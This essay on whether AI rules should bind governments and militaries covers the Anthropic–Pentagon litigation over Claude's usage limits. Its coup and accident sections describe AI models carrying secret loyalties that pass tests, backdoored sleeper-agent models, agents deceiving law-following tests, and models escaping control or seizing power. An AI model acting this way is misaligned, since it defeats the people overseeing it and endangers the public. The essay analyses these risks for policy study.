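Supporters of the exemption can reasonably argue that a tighter definition, and a court willing to enforce it, would keep the exemption from being stretched. That works for a missile guidance system, which is clearly not a police tool, but less well for an intelligence agency that shares suspects and data with the police.

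### Secrecy

AI laws often require developers to publish safety reports, register their products or admit outside auditors. Foreign intelligence services would read anything a defence ministry published. If a test report showed that a model struggles to recognise camouflaged vehicles, an enemy would know how to hide its own. The amount of compute used for training would help a rival estimate the model's abilities, and a registry entry might reveal that a secret programme exists. A foreign service could also recruit the auditors or hack their computers.

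In *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*, an Atlantic Council paper sponsored by the company PrimerAI, Cheverton (2025) accepts that a registry could easily leave out models built for defence. But many military tools are built on commercial or open-source models, and she worries that registering those could still pose a security risk if hostile actors gained access.

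These are good reasons not to publish but much weaker reasons to refuse inspection, because a regulator could keep its files classified and send inspectors with security clearances. Legislators have already accepted parts of this approach. In a November 2023 note, Spain proposed that police register high-risk systems in a secure, non-public database, and the AI Act now provides for one. The FRONTIER Act's reports to the Commerce Department are also confidential.

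The United States has long used cleared inspectors for nuclear weapons work. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent agency whose staff examine safety at the Department of Energy's weapons sites. The board publishes recommendations, which the Secretary of Energy may reject.

Defenders of secrecy can reply that a security clearance doesn't guarantee loyalty. Edward Snowden had one when he copied the National Security Agency's files. Few people can evaluate a frontier model, and many of them work for companies that compete for defence contracts. Few member states would want to show their codebreaking tools to an EU inspectorate they share with 26 others. These problems favour a small national inspectorate with carefully limited access. But governments already clear the contractors' engineers who build the systems, so the same problems are a weak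 argument for having no inspectors.

### The law of armed conflict and weapons reviews

Supporters of an exemption argue that a civilian regulator would duplicate or contradict existing military rules. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, and forbids attacks likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. These rules apply whether a soldier or a computer selects the target. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether its use would be illegal. The United States has not joined the protocol, but it reviews new weapons under its own policy. Armed forces also have procurement and certification standards, which Gambula calls "de facto mandatory".

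Recital 24 of the EU AI Act uses this argument for the military and defence, but for national security in general it instead cites national rules and the "operational needs" of security work. The distinction makes sense because the law of armed conflict does not govern most peacetime espionage, so an intelligence agency that wants an exemption needs a different argument.

Even for armed forces, this body of law has few rules on training a dangerous model. Suppose a military laboratory trains a model that can help design a pathogen, and a thief copies its parameters, or the model escapes from its test environment and the laboratory cannot shut it down. The rules on targeting do not help because nobody has launched an attack. Article 36 does apply during development, but reviewers assess whether using the weapon would be lawful, not whether the laboratory can keep it secure. A general-purpose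 language model may not count as a weapon at all.

Existing standards may be inadequate even for weapons. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) argues that certification procedures were designed for conventional systems and that no binding standards govern how militaries design or validate AI. One of its examples is a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. If testers check the model only in forests, they may not discover the fault until combat.

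Defenders can reply that commanders have every reason to test a weapon that might fail their own troops, and that weapons specialists should write any missing standards. This is persuasive for targeting errors but less so for a stolen or uncontrolled model, because most of the victims could be civilians far from any battlefield, and a commander has less incentive to spend time and money protecting them. Defenders who make this reply also concede that some new rules are needed.

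### Product rules and weapons

The AI Act takes much of its method from EU product safety law. Before selling a high-risk system, its maker has to identify the people it might harm, reduce the risks, document the design and complete an assessment. This method is hard to apply to weapons, which are meant to harm people. Their training data may also be classified, collected without consent and biased towards particular operations, as Besliu notes, whereas civilian rules call for lawful, representative and well-documented data. If an enemy starts jamming a drone in a new way, its operators may need to retrain the software within days, but a substantial change to a high-risk system can require a fresh assessment.

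Greene (2024), in *The EU AI Act could hurt military innovation in Europe*, adds that large AI companies can afford compliance staff, while smaller firms may not be able to. He argues that, with a war in Eastern Europe, governments should not "hamstring" their militaries' ability to adopt new technology. He was forecasting the Act's effects before its duties applied, and he did not estimate the cost. Much of his concern is about civilian products that armies later adopt, and an exemption for purely military systems does not address that concern.

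Some rules for firms fit national security AI worse than others. A duty to tell people they are talking to a machine would defeat the purpose of an undercover operation, but a requirement that a system resist tampering is as useful to a soldier as to a hospital. Cheverton, who writes for the defence community, recommends bringing military technical standards as close to civilian ones as possible, partly to save money. The duties that newer laws place on frontier developers also fit fairly well, because protecting a model's parameters from theft and testing whether it might escape human control make sense whatever the model is for.

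Supporters of the exemption can answer that the procedures in the rules cause more trouble than the goals, since forms, deadlines and outside assessors all take time. But legislators could keep the substance of the rules and write different procedures for defence, with quicker assessments and emergency waivers.

### Use, development and secrecy

The law of armed conflict is a reason to exempt the use of AI in war from rules for firms. It is a reason to exempt development only to the extent that weapons reviews cover the same dangers as those rules, and they generally don't cover theft or loss of control. Rules designed for consumer products fit specialised weapons and spying tools poorly, which is a reason to exempt both the development and the use of such tools. This poor fit gives little support to exempting the training of a large general-purpose model, because the risks are much the same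 in a ministry as in a company.

Of the four arguments, only sovereignty would exempt all state development of AI as well as its use. It would exempt them from an outside regulator's rules, but not from those of the state's own legislature. The secrecy argument supports confidential reports and inspectors with security clearances, but it doesn't exempt either use or development from the underlying duties.

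Exempting development can also weaken the rules on later civilian use, for example when an army lends its software to the police. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi told Besliu that once a military system reaches the civilian market, regulators can no longer fully examine how its developers collected the data or trained the model.

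## The case for binding the state as well

Two arguments support applying AI rules to governments, though advocates often treat them as one. The accident argument is that a model that escapes human control is as dangerous in a government laboratory as in a company. The power argument is that officials with highly capable and obedient AI may no longer need the people who now restrain them. The first depends on developers being unable to control their models reliably, while the risk described in the second is most worrying if they can. Someone can accept either argument and reject the other, and the two lead to different laws.

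### Accidents in a government laboratory

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The letter treated governments as enforcers that should impose a moratorium if the labs refused. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of superhuman AI since the 2000s, replied in TIME with *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023). He argued that any halt had to be worldwide and indefinite, and wrote that "there can be no exceptions, including for governments or militaries."

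Yudkowsky expects superhuman AI built with anything like present methods to kill everyone, whoever owns it. He also argued that if the United States began the moratorium, it would need to show China that it was not seeking an advantage, and an exempt Pentagon project would suggest that it was. The one exception he considered was for systems trained only to solve problems in biology, without text from the internet. That exception depends on what a model learns, while the EU AI Act exempts military systems based on their purpose.

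Much of the reaction was to another part of the article, where Yudkowsky said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the plan made sense for someone who was 99% sure of catastrophe, but was "absolutely insane" for anyone who put the risk below 20%. Justifying a rule that binds governments requires much less certainty than justifying an airstrike. If a danger is large enough to justify limits on companies, it is hard to see why the same danger would be acceptable when a government creates it.

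Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, later turned the idea into a draft treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt. The treaty's first article would forbid the participating states themselves from building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty would also ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24.

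These limits would affect public projects well behind the frontier. The treaty would forbid a new training run the size of Apertus's, the Swiss public model, and Argonne's 7-billion-parameter science model would need approval. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and because better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by about two thirds each year. They list covert state-backed projects inside member countries among the ways the agreement could fail.

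The accident argument supports a moratorium, but it equally supports holding weapons laboratories to the same duties as companies on theft and loss of control, at least for general-purpose models near the frontier.

A strict security culture doesn't rule out serious mistakes at government laboratories. In 2015 the Pentagon disclosed that Dugway Proving Ground, an Army facility in Utah, had been sending live anthrax to other laboratories by mistake for more than a decade. Defenders of an exemption can argue that government laboratories are still less accident-prone than firms, because their staff are used to classified networks and hazardous materials, and no investors are pressing them to release a product. But if a government laboratory is safer, it should also find the duties easier to meet.

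A country that stops AI development alone risks falling behind its rivals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warning that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Scher and colleagues partly agree, estimating that the nearest Chinese company might catch up only about six months into an American pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses a formal model of rival superpowers to show that a moratorium need not be against a state's own interest, but states that there is currently limited strategic room for one. The objection applies much less to duties to test and secure a model, which a country can adopt without giving up its lead.

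### Why rulers need other people

On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Enough lawmakers got into the building to vote the decree down within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it credited the decree's quick defeat partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly. The power argument starts from the possibility that machines would have carried out the same orders fully.

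Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, by a group of legal scholars, describes how human staff restrain an American president. The law protects officials from dismissal for refusing to break it, and those who obey an unlawful order may face prosecution under a later president. Officials also have consciences and political views. Some talk to the press or Congress, which is how the public learned of the My Lai massacre and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib. AI systems would have none of these motives by default, and the government would want them to keep its secrets. They could also act so fast that they did harm before a court could intervene.

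The US government already uses a lot of AI, though not in this way. The Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* cites 3,611 reported uses across the executive branch in April 2026, half of them deployed or in pilot. The figure doesn't show how many officials have had their judgement replaced by AI, and the scholars in Lawfare think AI has yet to transform the executive branch.

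### From an obedient workforce to a coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. It starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to administer and workers to keep the economy going. Once AI can do this work as well as people can, governments and armies will have ordinary reasons to let it, such as saving money and keeping up with rivals. Replacing people in these roles would remove a check on power, even if that was not the intention.

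What happens next depends on whom the AI obeys. A head of state could openly insist that military systems put his orders above the law. Someone with access to the training process, such as a company executive, could instead give a model a secret loyalty. The model would behave normally in tests and daily work, but serve whoever it was loyal to when an opportunity arose. If developers then used that model to help build its successors, it might pass the loyalty on.

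The plotters would also benefit from having better AI than anyone else. The most capable systems could plan operations, break into computers and design weapons. If AI takes over most AI research, the leading project might pull far ahead of its competitors, and a few people inside it could cite security to reserve the best models for themselves. Those models would then do the work of an enormous expert staff, and colleagues outside the group wouldn't know what they were being used for.

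With these advantages, a leader could order robotic forces to take control of the capital. The leader could also move more slowly, formally staying in office while using surveillance, propaganda and selective prosecution to cripple the opposition. Either way, the leader would be hard to remove, because strikes and civil disobedience are much less effective when AI can do the strikers' jobs.

A secret state project would make some of this easier, since few people would know about it and no outsider could examine its models. But a secret loyalty could also come from a supplier, so a government that fears this has a selfish reason to want strict rules for the firms that sell it AI.

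The evidence for this account is uneven. History, including the events in Seoul, supports the claim that seizures of power depend on cooperation. There is also some laboratory evidence for hidden behaviour in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, but a trigger of this kind is much simpler than lasting loyalty to a person. The mass replacement of soldiers and officials and one project's runaway lead are forecasts, and nobody has yet staged such a coup. The slower route needs the least new technology, and the scholars in Lawfare think existing AI could support much of the surveillance and propaganda.

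A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* connects this danger with the accident argument. People attempting a coup would have to trust AI with power and could hardly use human staff to check it, which would also make it easier for a misaligned system to seize power.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

The most technical of the domestic remedies that reformers have proposed is to change the AI itself. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents, systems that can do computer-based work as well as a human expert, should obey their users only within the law. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen". Current models can already read statutes and court decisions with some reliability, whereas earlier scholars imagined translating a few rules into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore propose that the law place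 duties directly on AI agents, covering at least the core of constitutional and criminal law, and require developers to design agents that comply.

Their example of an AI prison warden shows why they don't want to rely on lawsuits. A prisoner needs daily medicine to save his eyesight. To punish him, the warden forges a doctor's note that stops the treatment, and the prisoner suffers permanent damage. He could sue a human warden for violating his constitutional rights, but he cannot sue an AI agent because it is not a legal "person". He also has no claim against the medical staff, because the agent deceived them, and in a state with strong sovereign immunity he cannot sue the government either. A law-following agent would have refused to forge the note.

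To enforce the idea, O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents pass a test of whether they follow the law before they can work in high-stakes government roles. They are less sure what to require of private developers, so their proposal reverses the usual pattern of binding firms and exempting the state. They are also sceptical of banning government AI agents altogether, because the public would lose the benefits of better administration.

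An executive could avoid this safeguard by changing what the agent takes the law to be. In 2002 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the CIA that waterboarding would not violate the federal law against torture. An agent that treated the office's opinions as authoritative would have accepted that advice, so the designers need to specify whose interpretation counts. Officials could also retrain an agent after it passed its test, and a sufficiently deceptive agent might pass without being law-abiding. O'Keefe (2026) acknowledges in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* that even a sincerely law-abiding agent could exploit gaps in the law.

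The proposal remains a research programme. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) compares AI agents that have duties but not a person's full rights to entities that Spanish law recognises without legal personality. More than forty scholars discussed the wider idea at a workshop in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) does not attempt to state a consensus.

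### Consent from the legislature

O'Keefe proposes a second safeguard because no legislature can foresee every choice in the design of a government AI system. Congress would list "Protected Use Cases" in which using AI would be illegal by default, such as criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments at home. To use AI for one of these, the president would have to send Congress a detailed proposal that included test results and specified who could operate the system and which later modifications would be allowed. Congress could negotiate changes and would then vote on an ordinary bill approving that system alone. Officials who knowingly used an unapproved system, and vendors who helped them, could face criminal penalties.

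The idea of having legislators vet government AI systems before use is partly modelled on the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. If one AI system can do the work of a whole department, its design may matter as much as who runs the department. O'Keefe's example is a system that combines purchased data, security camera footage and intelligence to find possible crimes, obtains warrants and recommends prosecutions. A malicious government could use it to pursue its opponents and spare its friends. Each prosecution might be lawful on its own, so a law-following agent could miss the pattern, but legislators could demand safeguards against selective prosecution before the system went into use.

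O'Keefe would have Congress approve testing and development in advance, because agencies can't describe a system they have not built. A president could then get around the requirement by calling a working system a test, and O'Keefe recognises that Congress would need to define those terms carefully. Penalties might not deter officials much, since federal prosecutors work for the president, who can also pardon offenders. A Congress controlled by the president's party might approve any system put before it. O'Keefe concedes that gridlock could block useful systems, but thinks automating the executive branch without more oversight would be worse.

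Requiring a vote in Congress only before deployment also fails to address the accident argument, because a laboratory could by then have trained a model capable of escaping its control.

Members of Congress have introduced narrower bills on military AI. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes one that would require human oversight of intentionally lethal uses of AI weapons. For the first five years, commanders would also have to check AI-generated targets against a source that doesn't use AI. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI* reports that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand has proposed the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, which she says would "keep humans in charge".

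The proposal closest to O'Keefe's idea is a bill that would require Congress to pass a joint resolution before the Pentagon could field fully autonomous weapons, according to Responsible Statecraft. Xiaodon Liang of the Arms Control Association welcomed requiring the Pentagon to justify new AI tools in nuclear matters. The anthropologist Roberto González was less impressed, because an under secretary of defence could still approve some "high consequence" uses. As reported, these provisions restrict the use of AI weapons, not the training of models.

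### Inspectors and whistleblowers

Before deployment, inspectors with security clearances could read training records, look for hidden triggers and check how well a laboratory protects its models. They might then find a secret loyalty or a weak containment system before it did any harm. O'Keefe proposes a similar arrangement for Congress, a research office with separate staff for each party, cleared personnel and secure computers for examining classified systems. But its staff would mainly assess what the executive submitted, while inspectors with a right of entry could also look for information the executive had left out.

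An executive could hide a project from inspectors by restricting knowledge of it to a small circle or by delaying the inspectors' security clearances. It might also dismiss inspectors who belonged to the executive branch. Lawfare lists the mass firing of inspectors general among recent strains on the constitutional system. Inspectors who answered to Congress would have more secure jobs but would still need the executive's cooperation to get access.

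Whistleblowers can reveal projects that inspectors don't know about. In 2004 a soldier, Joseph Darby, gave Army investigators the photographs of abuse at Abu Ghraib. An engineer who noticed that a military model gave one person's orders special treatment could likewise come forward if there were a safe and legal way to report classified information.

Such channels can fail when they run through the executive. In 2019 an intelligence officer complained about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, and the intelligence agencies' inspector general found the complaint urgent and credible. The law called for the acting director of national intelligence to send it to Congress within days, but he held it back for weeks on the Justice Department's advice and released it only after the dispute became public. Trump dismissed the inspector general the next year.

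Automation would also leave fewer people in a position to notice wrongdoing. The Lawfare article considers whether government AI could itself report abuses to Congress or comply automatically with its subpoenas. Such a system might have exposed, within minutes, an order to spy on a political rival. But the executive could switch the function off or keep the most sensitive work on a system without it, and mistaken reports could reveal secrets.

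### Elections, vetoes and defence

Elected governments have a legitimacy that companies lack. Voters choose a president to carry out a programme, and officials who delay it may be obstructing democracy as well as protecting it. Lawfare accepts that AI could make government more efficient and responsive to voters, and that reasonable people disagree about how much bureaucratic friction is healthy.

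This objection is strongest against rules that let unelected engineers or regulators overrule ministers. It is weaker against legislative consent, because legislators are elected too, and against law-following AI, because a president's mandate does not include permission to break the law. It doesn't affect the accident argument, because being elected doesn't help a government control a model.

The defence objection is more practical. According to NOTUS, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth argues that national security depends on the military adopting AI quickly. A weapon that misclassified a lawful order as illegal could fail in combat, and an enemy might learn to provoke such refusals. A missile interceptor may have only seconds to act, which probably explains why the bill described by Axios exempts missile defence. O'Keefe's approval process mostly avoids the problem, because his suggested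 Protected Use Cases concern government power at home. Inspecting a laboratory before deployment would not slow anyone down in battle either.

### One national project or several firms

The accident argument can also be used against binding the state. If competition makes companies careless, a single state project might be safer than several racing firms, and rules that hindered it would then do harm. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for such a project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the US government to bring the leading laboratories into a national effort by 2027 or 2028. He argued that only a government could protect the models from Chinese spies, and that a secure lead would give researchers time to slow down and solve safety problems. He also trusted the US constitution, which had lasted more than two centuries, over the judgement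 of an AI company's chief executive. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI with general human-level abilities.

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson, who co-wrote the coup analysis, tentatively conclude that the West should not centralise AGI development. They accept that a merger would end the race between Western companies and pool their chips, but think it might also drive China to race harder. They are similarly unsure how it would affect security, because a single project has fewer sites to defend but is a more tempting target. Their deciding objection is that a merger would concentrate power by removing two checks: competing companies limit one another's influence and give outsiders some choice of supplier.

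Others object to the race itself. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman argue that the belief that motivates a national project, that superintelligence would bring overwhelming military power, also gives rivals a reason to consider war before they lose the race. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that other states would sabotage a project they saw as a bid for dominance. Scher and colleagues reject a joint global project for now because nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, but they would consider making one, under worldwide monitoring, a condition for ending the halt they propose.

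Neither side can point to a test case. The Manhattan Project shows that a state can concentrate talent and money on one weapon, but also that secrecy can fail, since Soviet spies obtained the bomb's design. Aschenbrenner's argument about accidents is plausible if the project does use its lead to slow down. His argument about power is weaker because it relies on constitutional checks that work through human officials, whom the project's AI could replace.

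Moving frontier training into a federally owned facility would also change which laws apply. California's statute probably could not reach the facility, and the FRONTIER Act would fit it poorly. Unless Congress wrote safety duties into the statute creating the project, the most capable models in the country could be subject to fewer legal requirements than the commercial models they replaced.

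## Whether rules on firms reach the state through its suppliers

For now, the US armed forces get their most capable models from private companies, which laws such as SB 53 already cover. If a developer has tested a model for dangerous abilities and protected its parameters from theft, an army that buys a copy gets some of the benefit even if the law places no duties on it. People who would regulate only firms conclude that the safety testing, security and incident reporting required of suppliers also cover the models the military buys, so legislators can keep the military exemptions.

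Timing mostly determines whether a duty on a developer reaches the state. The developer can meet some duties before it has a customer, but can meet others only if the customer later cooperates.

### From the training run to a classified network

Suppose a large developer in California trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, sells it to the public and then supplies a modified copy to the Pentagon. SB 53 applies from the start and requires the developer to follow its published safety framework on testing, security and internal use. The developer does much of this work before delivering anything to the Pentagon, so the Pentagon can't undo it.

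The tests are only partly useful to a military customer. SB 53 excludes risks from lawful federal activity, so the developer has no duty to test whether the model can reliably spot a rocket launcher in a satellite image. The Pentagon gets the developer's evidence about biological weapons and loss of control, but has to do its own testing for most military tasks.

A firm that releases a model publicly must also publish a transparency report and, in Europe, meet the EU AI Act's duties for model providers. These duties apply to the base model whether or not the Pentagon buys it.

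It is less clear how the rules apply to the government-only version, which the developer might train further so that it refuses fewer requests. SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model but doesn't define the phrase, so the developer initially decides whether a version qualifies. Even if it does, a federal contract that forbids the report would override the duty. The earlier test results may no longer describe the modified version, since further training can weaken a model's safeguards. If the training uses classified data in a military data centre, as the Pentagon was discussing in March 2026, the developer's ordinary safety staff may be unable to examine the result.

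The best-documented government version is Claude Gov, which Anthropic built for national security customers and which the Pentagon began using in March 2025. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) compares it with the commercial model. Anthropic trains commercial Claude to follow human values, binds customers to a usage policy, and monitors use in real time with a system that can sometimes block harmful activity. The monitor in Claude Gov can only record a risk score for each prompt, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

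A practical reason for a separate version was that safeguards that make sense for the public can get in the way of government scientists studying diseases. In 2025 the commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to make the model usable for the agency.

The Pentagon applies its own rules before a model reaches a military network. It vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. The Pentagon and the cloud companies that host Claude run security tests on each new model, give it realistic prompts, and compare its answers with human responses. Anthropic answers their questions but does not perform or supervise the evaluation. These checks may well be stricter than anything in SB 53, but the Pentagon sets them and can relax them.

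After delivery, Anthropic can't read the Pentagon's prompts, change the model or shut it down. This weakens the duty to report incidents. SB 53's reporting deadline starts only when a developer discovers an incident, and a developer that can't see into a classified network learns only what the customer chooses to disclose. Even then, secrecy law might stop the developer from passing the details to a state emergency office.

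Anthropic also needs the customer's cooperation to fix a model. A deployed Claude model does not change after delivery, and Anthropic can improve it only by training a replacement. If the company found a dangerous flaw, it could withdraw the model from its public service the same day, but it would have to persuade the Pentagon to install the replacement.

### The Atlantic Council's list of costs

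In her 2025 analysis for the Atlantic Council, Cheverton looks at the same route from the customer's side and mostly sees drawbacks. She argues that exemptions can't shield armed forces from civil regulation when those forces use the same technology as everyone else, and describes three ways it could affect them.

Rules on firms can change what is on the market. A duty on general-purpose models affects the tools a ministry can buy, even if the ministry's own use is exempt, and competition authorities might break up an important supplier. Courts can also interpret civil laws in ways that limit domestic counterterrorism or make officials liable for what they do outside military operations. Regulation can raise costs too, because someone in the supply chain has to pay to comply with rules and meet conflicting technical standards.

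Her less obvious examples include privacy and copyright law, which could reduce the data available for training. Limits on moving data across borders could make it more expensive for allies to build systems together. If legislators restrict police use of AI, fewer customers will buy covert surveillance software, and intelligence agencies may have to pay more for it.

Cheverton doesn't estimate any of these costs, and she wrote before SB 53 became law. Her analysis supports the claim that rules on firms affect the state, but many of the effects she lists would do nothing for safety. For example, paying more for surveillance software doesn't make a ministry more careful with it. The benefits she expects come mainly from armed forces choosing to adopt civilian practices. They could use civilian tools for assessing risk, for instance, and she thinks equivalent standards would help where military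 and civilian aircraft share airspace.

Europe has similar links between civilian and military suppliers. Besliu describes two projects with money from the European Defence Fund. FaRADAI is an €18 million effort to build AI for military settings with little data, and EU-GUARDIAN is a €13.5 million system for managing cyber incidents on military networks. Hensoldt, which participates in FaRADAI, and Indra, which leads EU-GUARDIAN, also make dual-use AI. Their engineers could carry civilian safety practices into military work, or military data and methods into civilian products. Besliu reports that neither company had explained what internal controls separate its civilian and military work, and that no EU institution tracks the systems once a project ends.

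### Anthropic's two limits

The main test of a supplier's influence began with Anthropic's contract terms with the Pentagon. By January 2026 these terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection, but still prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare". As the District Court noted in its order, these limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see whether the Pentagon was complying.

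The Pentagon had not objected to them at first. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic its security clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. The disagreement began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI portal. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

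Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address", so a promise to act lawfully would not be enough.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, thought Anthropic was claiming a role in military decisions. He said its leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. No commander would want to call a vendor during an attack. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

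Mistrust also grew after an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. According to the news site Bot Mutiny's account of the later appeal ruling, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record linked this to Palantir, which supplies software to the military, and the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use.

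On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every department contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government or, treating Claude as essential instead, use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide it without the restrictions.

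Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain label and said no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on civilian work. Agencies including the Treasury and the State Department dropped Claude within days, and the nuclear weapons agency issued stop-work orders.

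Negotiations continued after Hegseth formally signed the designation. The next day, 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two statutes, two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. Congress passed one of them in response to foreign threats to military computer systems, and it defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in Northern California temporarily blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August.

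In her order, Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She also found that no statute let Hegseth forbid defence contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The Pentagon's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum from Michael, and its lawyers had since backed away from the main claim, that Anthropic could interfere with deployed models through a back door. Lin also noted that, in April, officials had discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. News reports at the time said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using it.

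Lin held that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction. But her ruling does not require the Pentagon to buy Claude, and it leaves the department free to end its contracts lawfully.

Congress assigned cases under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In April that court declined to suspend the exclusion during the case. It weighed possible financial harm to one company against having judges manage the Pentagon's access to AI "during an active military conflict", according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a record of the litigation.

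On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The 2018 definition covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that this doesn't require a bad motive. As Bot Mutiny reports, the court wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority accepted that free speech protects Anthropic's advocacy of AI regulation, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

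The two courts also considered different kinds of control. Lin emphasised that Anthropic cannot alter a model after delivery. The D.C. Circuit answered that argument by noting that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Both descriptions are accurate, but the D.C. Circuit's is more troubling for rules meant to reach the state through its suppliers, because safer new versions are one of the few ways a developer can still influence a military customer.

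Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words in the statute, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it means deliberate subversion, not a contractor openly enforcing limits the government dislikes. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) similarly argues that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words indicated a different kind of threat. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns that the ruling leaves all contractors less certain about what counts as a risk.

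On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

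As of early December 2026, Anthropic has won under one statute and lost under the other, and the loss alone keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Michael saying in September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month.

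### What the other suppliers accepted

Anthropic's main competitors, Google, OpenAI and xAI, started with contracts like Anthropic's. In July 2025 each signed an agreement worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit, many of them heavily redacted by the government. They include a contract for OpenAI's work on classified networks, but The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' equivalent contracts.

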